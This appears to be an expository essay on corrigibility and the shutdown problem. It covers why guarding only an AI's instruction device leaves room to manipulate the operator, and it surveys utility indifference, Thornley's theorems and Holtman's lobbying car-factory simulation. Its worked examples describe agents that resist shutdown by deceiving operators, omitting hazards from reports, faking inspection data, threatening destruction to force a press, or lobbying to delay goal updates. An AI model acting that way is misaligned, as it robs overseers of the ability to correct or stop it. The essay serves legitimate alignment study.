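# Protecting only an AI's instruction device, and the incentive to manipulate the person who uses it

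## What it means to protect only the instruction device

An AI agent is a software system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of an objective, such as running a factory or answering customers. The people responsible for an agent usually keep some means of stopping or redirecting it while it runs, such as a shutdown button, a keyboard or a message channel. Device-only protection guards only that means of control against the agent. The agent either cannot press the button, break it or forge a message, or has no reason to. But it can still inform, mislead, persuade or pressure the person who presses the button or writes the message.

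Researchers discuss such arrangements as part of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who make the correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term, and its definition covered manipulating the programmers as well as resisting them. The concern is that an agent can achieve most objectives better if it keeps running and keeps its current objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) treats shutdown and a change of goal as much the same event, since giving an agent a new goal amounts to shutting it down and starting a different one. An agent that foresees an unwelcome order may therefore have a reason to keep the order from arriving, which it can do by interfering with the device or manipulating the person who uses it.

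### The chain from the agent's action to its response

Take an agent that runs a warehouse. It directs the robots that fetch and pack goods, and its objective counts the parcels shipped. One person, the operator, supervises it and types orders such as "carry on" or "halt" at a terminal in a locked steel cabinet. The terminal is the instruction device. The digital value that the agent's software receives from it is the instruction signal. An order takes effect in five steps:

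1. The agent acts. It moves stock, schedules robots and writes the shift report.
2. The operator sees some of this, on camera or in the report, and forms a judgement about whether the work should go on.
3. The operator types an order.
4. The terminal turns the keystrokes into the instruction signal.
5. The agent's software reads the signal, and the agent responds by obeying or by doing something else.

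*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) presents a formal model with nearly the same structure. It runs from the agent's first decision to the human's request, the agent's second decision, shutdown, and finally the human's utility (a number for how good the outcome is for that person). Its example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or it can wait for the request and then open a new chat window. The person is in control only if the chatbot does neither, so obeying the request is not enough by itself. The model does not separately represent a device, which in the warehouse sits between the human's request and the agent's second decision.

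### Where protection can go

Designers can intervene at any of the five steps. They can restrict what the agent does, or build it to obey whatever signal it reads. They can secure the terminal and its cable. They can also protect the operator's freedom to reach the terminal. For example, Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, imagines a video system that detects when one of the agent's robots is holding back a person walking towards the terminal.

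A rule that protects the operator's judgement is broader still. For example, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI model's conduct. Under it, the model must not deceive or manipulate its "principal hierarchy", the parties whose instructions it is meant to give weight to, and may influence their beliefs and actions only by legitimate means. This rule applies to the shift report as well as the terminal.

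Device-only protection is the narrowest of these choices that still deals with tampering, which means changing the signal by blocking, breaking or pressing the device. It does not limit operator manipulation, which means changing the signal by deceiving, pressuring, lobbying or otherwise improperly influencing the person who gives it.

Designers often end up protecting only the instruction device because of how they define a correction. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility thoughts II*, observed that they typically define it as a specific event, such as a button press, a charge in a wire or the arrival of an encoded signal. They then rely on the physical surroundings to make that event mean what they intend. For example, the button is in a room with someone who watches the AI and wants to press it at the right moments. The scheme depends on this person, but the definition doesn't mention them.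 Other definitions are broader. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown request, which the agent must not try to prevent. Under that wording, talking an operator out of a request would seem to count as a failure, just as jamming the terminal does.

### What the agent stands to gain

The formal work mostly assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the value it assigns to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

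Suppose that a full shift in the warehouse ships 1,000 parcels and that a halt at noon leaves the total at 400. If the agent puts the probability of a halt at one half, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 400 = 700. Now suppose that a storage rack has begun to lean, and that the operator is likely to order a halt on hearing of it. By leaving the rack out of the shift report the agent cuts the probability of a halt to 0.1, at a cost in time worth 10 parcels. Its expected utility becomes 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 400 − 10 = 930, a gain of 230. In general, if an action lowers the probability of a halt from *p* to *q* and costs *c*,

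gain = (*p* − *q*) × (value if work continues − value if it halts) − *c*.

This sum does not depend on how the AI lowers the probability. Cutting the terminal's cable and trimming the report differ here only in how far they lower the probability and how much the AI loses by doing them.

A positive gain of this kind is an incentive, whether or not the agent acts on it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) adds a condition. An agent that treats its goal as settled benefits from a lower chance of human override, other things equal, but this benefit becomes an incentive only if some available action would secure it and leave the agent better off overall. Where no such action exists, Clark calls it a regret. The agent might remove the overseers, comply, make itself indispensable or influence people, depending on how much it would have to give up for each. On that account, a stronger cabinet increases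 what the agent must give up to take one of these routes but doesn't change the others.

An incentive is also different from an intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its course of action, while an incentive concerns whether control over some variable would help or harm the best courses of action. A misleading shift report could come from an agent that had computed the 230 parcels or from one that simply writes bad reports.

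Researchers dispute how often real agents would have such an incentive. Thorstad argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so the usefulness of staying switched on for one goal does not show that it serves them all together. In the warehouse example, this would mean that the 1,000 and the 400 may be wrong, because an agent that also put enough value on doing as the operator wishes would gain little or nothing by avoiding a halt. The objection is sound against any claim that all agents resist orders, but it is weaker against an agent whose objective is known to leave out such values. Clark points out that even a goal of human welfare, which rules out destroying the people who hold the override, may favour managing them so that they never use it. Under the same analysis, deference can be the better choice for an agent that is unsure of its own objective.

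### Removing the ability and removing the wish

Device-only protection comes in two forms, which follow a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, designers can limit an advanced AI's abilities or motivate it to pursue goals that serve human interests. In the warehouse, the steel cabinet limits the AI's ability to tamper with the device. Changing the objective, for example by deducting 5,000 parcels for any contact with the cabinet, reduces its motivation to tamper.

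*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes two ways to protect a stop button. Engineers can design the agent and the button so that the agent would have to use substantial physical resources to press or disable it. They can also add explicit rules to the agent's objective against actions that may harm the button's physical parts. Even the physical measure works partly by discouraging the agent, because attacking the button would leave it fewer resources for its other work.

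Soares and colleagues objected to relying on obstacles alone. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a very capable agent might get around barriers that its makers thought solid. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) formalizes this worry for agents that learn a person's goals by watching that person act. A shutdown button that overrides the agent's action stops a faulty agent, but the agent resists again if it discovers another way to prevent shutdown, such as by avoiding situations where anyone can press the button.

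Rules in the objective can fail similarly when each rule targets a single act. Hudson describes a small grid world in which an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on its way to a target tile. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Without such rules, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, its best plan is to detour to the button and press it first. Penalising the detour as well would be enough in so small a world, but in a larger one the designers cannot list every method of preventing a signal, and the agent may notice channels that they missed. A warehouse operator who reads the agent's reports is also a channel for preventing a signal, and the designers know about it from the start.

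### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the later analysis rests on a kind of drawing called a causal influence diagram. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the conventions. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the quantity it maximises, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first can causally influence the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the warehouse, leaving out the dotted arrows and folding the agent's response into the last step, the influences are these:

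- agent's action → operator's judgement → instruction signal → parcels shipped
- agent's action → instruction signal → parcels shipped (tampering)
- agent's action → parcels shipped (ordinary work)

To find what the agent might gain by controlling, one starts at its action and follows the arrows forward to the quantity it maximises. Anything on the way is a candidate. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this exact for an agent with a single decision. They say that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, under every optimal policy,

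E[*U* with *X* set as decision *d* would set it] ≠ E[*U*],

where E[*U*] is expected utility given what the agent observes, and everything apart from *X* and its consequences stays as it was. In words: if the agent could choose a decision purely for its effect on *X*, would the choice matter to its utility? They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to utility.

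Device-only protection deletes the direct arrow from the agent's action to the instruction signal. The signal still lies on a chain from action to parcels, because the action can affect the operator's judgement, which in turn affects the signal. Deleting the arrow from action to judgement would break that chain too, but the result would be unacceptable, because an operator unaffected by anything the agent does would learn nothing about the leaning rack and have no grounds for a halt. *REALab* (2020), which concerns an automated personal assistant that learns from its user, makes the general point that any feedback that runs through a user is open to influence, since the assistant's actions can change how the user gives feedback later.

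A designer can also break the chain at a later link. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, so it may gain by shifting its users' opinions. The paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts can still change opinions, but changing them no longer increases the system's reward. The paper notes that the same analysis applies if an overseer's behaviour replaces the user's opinion.

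A diagram can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may influence another. For example, if the warehouse operator halts work at noon every day whatever the report contains, the agent gains nothing by rewriting the report, even though the diagram is the same.

### The case for guarding only the signal

There is a good reason to leave the path through the operator open, even though it is so easy to see. A signal is well defined, so engineers can say exactly which value in the agent's software counts as "halt", wire a terminal to supply it, and test the connection. Nobody can define or test in the same way whether the operator has reached a judgement without improper influence.

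Holtman made this argument in 2020 for a safety layer that does more than a lock, because it also compensates the agent when its orders change. The reasoning applies to any designer who must decide what to measure. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase because sensors exist that detect broken vases, and Holtman's camera for detecting restrained humans is also feasible. But no one can build a sensor that unambiguously detects unwanted manipulation, whereas the signals that the safety layer requires are easy to implement. If the penalty relies on a rough substitute, an agent with a great deal at stake has a strong incentive to look for influence that the penalty's wording misses. Present-day language models could score an agent's reports for deceit, which is closer to a manipulation sensor than anything available in 2020, but an agent that benefits from a good score could search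 for misleading reports that pass.

Holtman gives another reason that applies to agents that learn. A rule about effects in the outside world depends on the agent's knowledge of what its actions do, and that knowledge is imperfect when the agent is first switched on. A rule that refers only to the agent's internal signals can hold from the start.

These are strong reasons to give the device the first and strongest protection, but they concern feasibility and don't show that the operator needs less protection than the terminal. Armstrong's post shows how much the narrow definition can permit. If the definition doesn't include the operator in what the agent must preserve, it treats a human at the keyboard and a robot that types the same keys as equivalent. Only other considerations, such as the resources the swap would take or a rough rule against harming people, then count against replacing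 the human with the robot. Armstrong's alternatives are to define the operator properly, which he calls very tricky, to secure the operator physically and cognitively, or to hope that the AI learns early not to do harm.

In the warehouse, the agent gained 230 parcels by trimming its report. It did not need access to the cabinet to do this, so a better lock would not reduce the gain. For any design that protects only the instruction device, the question is therefore what the agent can still gain from the person who uses it.

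## The shutdown button model: deceiving the programmers pays like blocking the button

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that stops when its operators press a button, does nothing to influence whether they press it, and otherwise does its work well. Soares and colleagues studied it in 2015, with the agent's programmers as the operators. They chose shutdown, a crude form of correction, because it is simple enough to treat mathematically, and they did not expect anyone to use their formulas in a real machine.

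The worry that an AI might take control of the person at the button is older than the shutdown button model. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could still defect if it first took control of "the explosives, the detonators or the human who will press the button".

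### Three steps and two utility functions

The 2015 model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, such as shutting down or carrying on.

For each first action *a*, the agent has an estimate *p*(*a*) of the probability that the programmers will press the button. The model represents the programmers only through this number. In the warehouse, it would combine the effects of what the operator sees and concludes, the keystrokes, and the wiring of the terminal.

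The agent's objective has two parts. The normal utility *N* is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and the button exists because *N* may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility *S* rewards stopping safely. In the simplest version, *S* has a fixed value *k* if the agent shuts down after a press and a lower value if it does not. The obvious way to combine them is to set the agent's utility *U* equal to *N* when nobody presses the button and *S* when somebody does.

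Soares and colleagues set five requirements for any such combination:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in any other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
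5. In all other respects, the agent pursues *N*.

The obvious combination meets the first requirement, because once the button is pressed, shutting down is worth more than carrying on. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, measures much the same thing by testing whether an agent complies with a shutdown request after it arrives. According to the paper, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant. The requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press are much harder to meet.

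### One inequality for a lie and a locked door

Write *v*(*a*) for the normal utility that the agent can get after first action *a* if nobody presses. Since the agent will shut down after a press and collect *k*, the expected utility of *a* is

E[*U* ; *a*] = (1 − *p*(*a*)) × *v*(*a*) + *p*(*a*) × *k*.

Suppose an action *m* yields less than a default action *d* if nobody presses the button, so *v*(*m*) < *v*(*d*), but also makes a press less likely, so *p*(*m*) < *p*(*d*). Soares and colleagues call *m* a manipulative action. Their examples are deceiving the programmers and physically keeping them from the button.

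Let *x* be what the agent gives up, *v*(*d*) − *v*(*m*), and let *y* be the drop in the chance of a press, *p*(*d*) − *p*(*m*). Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

E[*U* ; *m*] − E[*U* ; *d*] = *y* × (*v*(*m*) − *k*) − (1 − *p*(*d*)) × *x*.

The first part is the gain from moving some probability away from shutdown, worth *k*, and towards continued work, worth *v*(*m*). The second part is the cost, which matters only in the cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. The difference is positive whenever

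*k* < *v*(*m*) − (1 − *p*(*d*)) × *x* / *y*.

The agent prefers the manipulative action to the default if shutdown is worth less than a certain threshold (Theorem 1 of the paper).

As in the earlier calculation for the shift report, the two inequalities that define *m* do not depend on how the agent lowers the probability, so the same algebra applies whether it lies to the programmers or locks a door.

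The definition also fails to distinguish deception from honest reassurance. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that makes an extra effort to ensure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands. This effort helps convince the programmers that the agent is safe, which makes them less likely to press the button, but nobody would call it manipulation. Soares and colleagues state that the inequalities are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

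A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post about the same model, described a case that is harder to classify. An AI whose job is to make money for its owner persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The AI may be doing its job, or it may be bribing its owner to leave it switched on. Another commenter suggested inspecting the AI's reasoning to see whether it counted the lower chance of shutdown as an advantage. The first commenter doubted this would settle it, since people also end up in power without consciously aiming for it.

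### Sealing the button in a worked example

Suppose that shutdown is worth 0 to the warehouse agent and that it can choose between three first actions:

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 10 | 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Block the button | 9 | 10% | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Talk the operator round | 9.5 | 20% | 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 |

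The agent blocks the button. If the designers then seal the device so that the agent cannot block it, the agent manipulates the operator instead, for an expected utility of 7.6, compared with 5 if it does not interfere. The seal removes only 0.5 of the 3.1 that the agent could gain by interfering. It also shifts the interference from the button to the operator, whom the agent had no need to manipulate while blocking gave it a higher expected utility.

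When the value of shutdown is raised so that *k* is above 5, the agent prefers persuading the operator to blocking the button, even if the button has no seal. Persuasion leaves it with more if nobody presses, and the extra risk of a press matters less. By the formula for the threshold, blocking stops being worthwhile when *k* reaches 7.75, but persuasion remains worthwhile until *k* reaches about 8.67. Between these values, the agent would leave an unprotected button alone and still manipulate the person who uses it.

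### When shutdown is worth too much

If *k* is too high, the agent has the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. If shutdown is worth 20, carrying on as normal has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Sending a robot to press the button gives a 95% chance of a press and a value of 9 if the robot fails, for an expected utility of 19.45. Frightening the operator by driving robots too close to the staff gives a 90% chance of a press and a value of 9.5 if nobody presses, for an expected utility of 18.95. Sealing the button would stop the robot from pressing it, but frightening the operator would still be worth almost 4 more than working normally.

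Theorem 2 gives the general result that, for any action that has some downside for the agent but raises the chance of a press, there is a value of *k* above which the agent prefers that action to the default. Soares and colleagues considered this potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference page on the problem, likewise treats the robotic arm as less worrying than the possibility that the AI will "try to motivate the programmers into pressing it".

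In the simple model, the designers can avoid both incentives by setting *k* equal to the most that the agent could get if nobody presses the button, which is 10 here. Normal work is then worth 10, persuading the operator not to press 9.6, blocking the button 9.1, and either way of causing a press 9.95. Soares and colleagues add that a value near this point may be good enough if manipulation is hard, but that the designers must come closer to it as manipulation gets easier. A stronger seal helps by making tampering harder, but it doesn't make persuasion harder, so the easiest way of influencing the operator determines how precisely the designers must set *k*.

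They are unlikely to be that precise, because they would need to know how much utility the agent can obtain, and this changes as it works. An agent that starts out balanced gains a reason to prevent shutdown if it has good luck, since it then has more to lose, and a reason to cause shutdown if it has a setback.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in the 2010 paper, is meant to keep the balance automatically. It adjusts the utility of one outcome so that the agent expects the same utility from both, even if nobody understands the agent's utility function well enough to set the numbers by hand. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described the aim as an agent that neither blocks nor encourages changes to its values, at least in the update situations its programmers have provided for.

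Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three steps. After a press the agent receives *S* plus a compensation term *f* that depends on its first action:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press ; *a*] − E[*S* | press ; *a*].

Here E[*N* | no press ; *a*] is the average normal utility over the cases in which the agent does *a* and nobody presses the button. The other expectation is the average shutdown utility over the cases in which the agent does *a* and somebody presses it. The first part of *f* is a bonus that compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses by stopping. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the utility it expected from shutdown itself.

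Adding this up for the case of a press gives

E[*S* | press ; *a*] + E[*N* | no press ; *a*] − E[*S* | press ; *a*] = E[*N* | no press ; *a*].

Since both cases are worth the same, their probabilities drop out, and the agent's expected utility is the normal utility it expects when nobody presses, so E[*U* ; *a*] = E[*N* | no press ; *a*]. It follows (Theorem 4) that the agent chooses whichever action has the higher normal utility given no press, and that it will not give up any of that utility, however little, just to alter the chance of a press. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses, because *f* depends only on the first action and cannot affect the choice of the second. In a longer task, the designers need a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

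In the warehouse, the three actions are now worth 10, 9 and 9.5, whatever value the designers give to shutdown, so the agent carries on as normal. The compensation achieves more than a seal could, because it cancels the gain from persuading the operator as well as the gain from blocking the button.

But the theorem only covers manipulation that has some downside for the agent. If a lie has no downside, the agent is indifferent between telling it and not telling it. If honesty takes extra time, the agent will skip it. For example, suppose a warning about the leaning rack takes ten minutes to write and is useful only for helping the operator decide whether to call a halt. An agent that acts as though no halt will come has no reason to write it.

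Soares and colleagues proved a similar result about the systems an agent creates. Suppose an agent on a building site writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. It could make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it will not give up even a tiny amount of normal utility to do so, however large the penalty for runaway machinery in *S*. As *S* falls, the penalty part of *f* shrinks by the same amount, which fully compensates the agent. The scheme therefore fails the fourth requirement, and for the same reason it gives the agent no incentive to keep the operator well informed.

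The designers must also choose the right moment to compensate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines a naive compensation scheme that pays the agent, on shutdown, what it would have expected once it had reached a situation where somebody could press the button. The agent can still gain by avoiding those situations. The paper suggests instead paying it what it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

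### Managing the news

The most serious fault of the compensation in Soares and colleagues comes from the words "given no press". The agent ranks its actions by how well things go when nobody presses the button, so it can raise an action's rank by arranging for the button to be pressed in all the bad cases.

In their example, the agent gets a normal utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's average utility over the unpressed cases would be 10, and it therefore builds the arm.

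The arm has no effect on the coin. When the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down, and the compensation term scores the outcome as if the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis. He was criticizing decision theories under which people choose an act because it would be good news, even if it doesn't cause anything good. The example extends to any gamble, however unlikely the win. An agent could buy a lottery ticket, arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed if the ticket loses, and value the ticket as if it were certain to win.

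An arm needs access to the button, and device-only protection takes that access away. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its button may instead commit itself to destructive acts whenever something disappoints it, so that people press the button for it. Suppose that after tails the agent begins to wreck the stock, that the operator then presses with a probability of 90%, and that the damage brings the normal utility down to −5 if the operator does not press. After heads, nobody presses. The cases without a press then consist of heads, with probability 0.5, and tails with an operator who failed to react, with probability 0.05. The average over them is

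(0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5)) / 0.55 ≈ 8.6.

This is well above the 5 the agent expects from watching. The threat of a wrecked warehouse is now worth making because the compensation covers the damage whenever the operator responds.

Good news creates the reverse incentive. If the agent expects the programmers to shut it down whenever it achieves something it rates very highly, it gains by removing that tendency. The paper describes this as an incentive "to modify the programmers". The term that cancelled the gain from persuading the operator therefore gives the agent a new reason to control when the operator presses the button.

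Giving the two utilities constant weights does not fix this, because the AI can still choose which events go together with a press. Arbital's example is an AI that gives 75% of the weight to its normal utility in the cases without a press and 25% to its shutdown utility in the cases with one, regardless of the real chance of a press. If an asteroid is 99% likely to strike the Earth, this AI can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then acts as though the chance of a strike had fallen to 25%.

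### Events that the agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, separate the safe cases from the unsafe ones by whether the agent can rig the event its reward depends on. An event is unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A reward can depend on an unriggable event without giving the agent any reason to influence it, but if the event is riggable, the agent has a reason to rig it.

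They illustrate this with a robot at a concert venue. At the door it gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 if it asks for identification or if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake. Half of the visitors are adults, and two thirds of visitors look like they belong to their actual age group. A robot that gives wristbands only to people who look old enough earns an average of 149/300 (about 0.5) per visitor, while one that gives them to everybody earns 0.99. The robot therefore gives out wristbands to create customers, although they were meant to show it whom to serve.

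Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a one-off corrective reward for a planned change of objective. At the changeover, the robot receives the reward it could still have earned under its old objective, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. This cancels the gain from extra wristbands, so the robot does its job at the door properly and then serves whoever has a wristband.

The changeover in that example comes at a set time, but an operator decides when to shut the agent down after watching it. The button press is therefore riggable almost by design.

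Armstrong's original scheme avoided this difficulty by attaching the compensation instead to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the explosives go off. The AI is indifferent to this event and cannot influence it. The compensation compares only worlds with the same history before the event, so a coin that has already landed tails counts as tails in both.

The compensation distorts how the AI treats risk. The AI plans as if the measurement will come out the harmless way, even if the designers have made this extremely unlikely, because the compensation cancels all its losses in the other case. It would accept a bet that loses 1,000 when the explosives work and wins 1 when they fail. Soares and colleagues also objected that the agent takes bad gambles because it acts on incorrect beliefs. They suggested that replacing conditional probabilities with counterfactual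 reasoning might solve the problem of managing the news, but they did not work this out.

### Thornley's theorems and the price of patience

All of these results assume an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems under weaker assumptions. The agent in these theorems has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over the ways its future could go. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press.

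The First Theorem states that an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and that an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause one. It has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
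- It prefers a better chance of an outcome that it prefers.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between lotteries that it likes equally.
- It has no objection in itself to having tried to manipulate the button.

As in the 2015 model, trying to prevent a press means any action that lowers its probability, including misleading the operator.

An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be in that position. It also assumes completeness, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must prefer any improvement on X to Y.

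Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run is either long or cut short by a press of the shutdown button. It can find between 0 and 5 facts in either case, and between runs of the same length it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of them. In at least 30 pairs it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to prevent or cause a press.

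The Third Theorem concerns what the agent will pay. Suppose that the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is a modest amount of patience. Then:

1. It prefers 0 facts followed by 101 and then shutdown to 50 facts followed by 0 and then shutdown.
2. It is indifferent between 50 facts followed by 0 and then shutdown and 50 facts followed immediately by shutdown.
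3. So it prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed immediately by shutdown.

The agent will therefore give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the next step. By the same argument, an agent patient enough to swap 100 facts now for 101 later would give up 100. Requiring an agent to give up facts to manipulate the button is therefore poor protection if the agent is patient, but patience is part of what makes an agent useful. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, reaches the same conclusion from the theorems. Designers could make the agent impatient, but Thornley notes that this works only if they can ensure that manipulating the button requires giving up more than the agent is willing to.

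Training an agent to dislike manipulating the button would violate the last condition of the First Theorem, but Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on such training. Trainers who reward an agent for letting a person reach the button and penalise it for standing in the way may produce a general dislike of manipulation, or only a dislike of standing in the way. An agent with the narrower dislike could still hide behaviour that people would object to, give misleading arguments against pressing the button, or make promises and threats. As with the penalties in Hudson's grid world, the trainers cannot cover every method in advance, and a patient agent will make sacrifices to find one they missed. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection to written penalties.

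### Replies to the theorems

Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. For example, a dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when its owner asks. Thorstad therefore adds a step in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button. The request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that wants to avoid catastrophe may want to shut down. An agent that respects human preferences would also care whether it had obeyed or defied the request, which violates Thornley's condition about attempted manipulation.

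This is a good answer for an agent that has received a request to halt. It is weaker against manipulation of the operator, which can happen before any request is made. An operator who reads a misleading shift report never asks for a halt, so the agent never receives the evidence that would have changed its decision. Respect for human preferences could still protect the operator, but only if it covered the preferences the operator would have had after reading an honest report.

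Another commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asked why designers do not simply build an AI that prefers the button to be in whatever state it believes its operator wants. One reply was that the AI could then try to change what the operator wants. Another was that the AI would need other goals to be useful, and these could outweigh its preference about the button.

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures of different lengths, so it would have no reason to make its run longer or shorter. Thorstad objects to how much such an agent could lose. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it by three steps and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent extends the run,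 while the trained agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one. It would still choose at random however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no limit to how many it could miss.

The post itself raises a different difficulty, which is that an agent with no preference about the overall chance of a press may still care about which situations end in one. Suppose it expects a good unpressed outcome with probability 10%, a poor unpressed outcome with probability 40%, and a press with probability 50%. It could cause presses in 30% of cases, all of them ones where the poor outcome was coming, and prevent presses in another 30%, which then turn out well. The result is 40% good, 10% poor and still 50% pressed, but the operator has lost control over when a press happens.

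Thornley replied in the comments that resisting shutdown takes time and energy. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can use those resources on its task and do better no matter when shutdown comes. A rule that makes the agent prefer any option with this advantage would therefore rule out resistance. Thornley presented this as a hypothesis and asked for counterexamples.

One commenter answered that the AI could cause or avoid a shutdown by lying to its operators, and that inventing data often takes less effort than collecting it. In the warehouse, inspecting the racks takes an hour of the robots' time, which the agent can save by writing "all racks sound" without inspecting them. It then ships more parcels whatever hour the operator stops it, so Thornley's rule would favour the lie.

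## Lobbying in a simulated car factory

In the shutdown button model, an agent can either block the button or influence the people who press it. Koen Holtman's first paper on the subject, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a simulated world where only the second is possible. The agent runs a car factory, and none of its basic actions touches the button, so the button is perfectly protected. The agent can affect its instructions only by lobbying the people who give them. In 2020, Holtman used this world again to test a safety layer meant to remove the incentive to lobby.

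### The factory and the people who instruct it

The factory operates for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. At first, a petrol car earns a reward of 2 and an electric car earns 1. The people gradually discover the disadvantages of petrol cars, and after the sixth step they update the agent's goal. From then on, each new petrol car earns −2, while an electric car still earns 1. In the 2019 version, the people press a button that means "stop petrol car production", and in the 2020 version, they upload a new reward function at an input terminal. The earlier paper suggests reading the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the rewards as profit margins.

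The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying to delay the people's decision. A parameter *L*, the lobbying power, sets how many time steps each act of lobbying adds to the delay. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, *L* combines the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions can resist it. In that version, the agent can also lobby for an earlier decision using the same amount of resources.

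The agent maximises its total reward over the life of the factory, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Without this discount, an ordinary step gives a reward of 20 before the update and 10 after it, and a step with lobbying gives 18. Holtman chose these rewards to make lobbying worthwhile for the agent, so the simulation can't show how common the incentive is. It does show how an agent with the incentive behaves as its influence over people grows.

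### Reading the traces

The simulator prints each run as a line of symbols. A `p` is a step of petrol cars, `e` a step of electric cars and `>` a step with lobbying, while `#` marks the people's update. These are five of the runs in the 2019 paper:

| Lobbying power | Run | Acts of lobbying | When the update comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | `pppppp#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 0 | after step 6 |
| 0.2 | `ppppp>p#eeeeeeeeeeeeeeeeee` | 1 | after step 7 |
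| 0.6 | `p>>>>>>>>>>>>p#eeeeeeeeeee` | 12 | after step 14 |
| 1.0 | `ppppp>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>>p#` | 19 | after step 25 |
| 5.0 | `ppppp>pppp>pppp>pppp>pppp` | 4 | never |

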